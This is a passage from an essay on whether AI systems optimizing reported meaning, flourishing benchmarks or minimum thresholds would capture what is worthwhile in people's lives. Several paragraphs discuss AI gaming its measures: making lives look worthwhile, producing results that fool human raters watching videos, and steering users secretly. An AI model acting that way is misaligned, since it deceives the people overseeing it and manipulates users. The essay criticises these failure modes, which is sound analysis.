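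It is also unclear whether people need to have tried an alternative to be well informed about it. Someone who has never felt the pleasures Bostrom describes may underestimate them, while someone who is feeling them may be unable to judge, like the drugged Sisyphus. Bostrom adds that people's answers to questions about utopia may depend a good deal on the attitude they bring to the questions. An objectivist would say that everyone could be wrong even if they all agreed after careful reflection.

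Outside raters could examine people's lives instead of asking them how their lives feel. They might notice that the clerk's wife and colleagues are mistaken about the timesheets. But their ratings depend on what they see, and it might be easier for an AI system to make a life look worthwhile than to make it worthwhile. In the discussion of his post, Christiano imagines training AI to take actions that people would rate as acceptable after watching a video of the results. He thinks that this could prevent obvious disasters such as killing people, but that the videos might still look fine after things had gone badly wrong in ways too complicated for viewers to understand.

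AI developers could also choose a broader target than reported meaning. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, takes human flourishing as an aim for AI. Developers could then test systems on benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, with separate scores for health, relationships and meaning. If they measured meaning by questionnaire, the broader target would still omit worth. If judges scored a chatbot's advice, the benchmark would measure whether the advice sounded wise, but not what happened to the people who took it.

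A different approach is to stop maximizing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's view that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. In the nurse's case, designers could require at least six units of worthwhile activity. The best score would then be 12.9, only about 9% below the maximum, and she would do three times as much for her patients as without the requirement.

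This trade-off is attractive if someone can measure worthwhile activity. If the measure is poor, the system may work to make other things count as worthwhile. For example, a hospital could meet a six-unit minimum by relabeling paperwork as patient care. A limit weakens the incentive to go further once the nurse has met it, but it doesn't show which activities are worthwhile.

### Whose idea of worth?

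If designers write the list themselves, they may impose their own tastes on everyone who uses the system. Haidt worried that Wolf's examples reflected the politics of American professors. An AI company with similar tastes might steer Haidt's student, and every other rider who used its product, away from horses and toward political campaigns. People learn what is worth doing partly by watching others live differently, so if the system steered everyone wrong in the same way, they would lose much of the evidence that it was wrong.

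The problem may not be limited to the choice of examples. *Culture in the Code* argues that treating values as targets to optimize already assumes a particular view of what values are, an objection that a better measure of worth wouldn't answer. Its examples of traditions that wouldn't recognize that view of values include Confucian ethics and Ubuntu, an African philosophy that emphasizes people's ties to one another.

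Wei Dai, who also commented on Christiano's post, worries that groups of people might use AI to build their own versions of utopia, some of them objectively terrible, because nobody had guided them in thinking about values. Dai also worries that AI systems might permanently lock in a mistaken version of human values. The slaveholding town whose residents admired a plantation owner illustrates both dangers. Its residents would have given a terrible answer if asked what they valued, and letting its leading citizens program a machine to enforce their idea of a worthwhile life would also have had terrible results.

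On some theories, imposing even the right values on people can limit the meaning in their lives. Suppose an AI system correctly judges that nursing is more worthwhile than copying novels, and keeps nudging the copyist until he takes a job in a hospital. If he never comes to care about the work, it adds less meaning to his life on Wolf's and Kauppinen's theories, though not on Smuts's. Nyholm and Rüther ask whether people who rely on an AI system to tell them how to live by their own values would have less meaningful lives than if they had worked it out themselves.

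Designers can't avoid all of this by leaving worth out, because a system that treats reported meaning as the whole of meaning already follows a controversial theory. But they can avoid steering people secretly. People can argue with or ignore an open recommendation, whether it reflects a score or somebody's idea of worth, but they can't do either if they don't know a system is influencing them.

The designers could also build a system that helps people judge for themselves, without trying to maximize anything about their lives. It could tell the clerk that somebody shreds his timesheets, show the copyist what else he might do with his love of Tolstoy, and disagree with either of them if asked. Wolf's preference for giving people opportunities, such as music lessons and national parks, suggests a similar approach. The designers would still have to decide which opportunities to offer and which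 facts to mention, so their values would have some influence on people's judgments. And the clerk's score would probably fall when he heard about the shredder, so a company that judged the system by reported meaning would have a reason to stop it from telling him.
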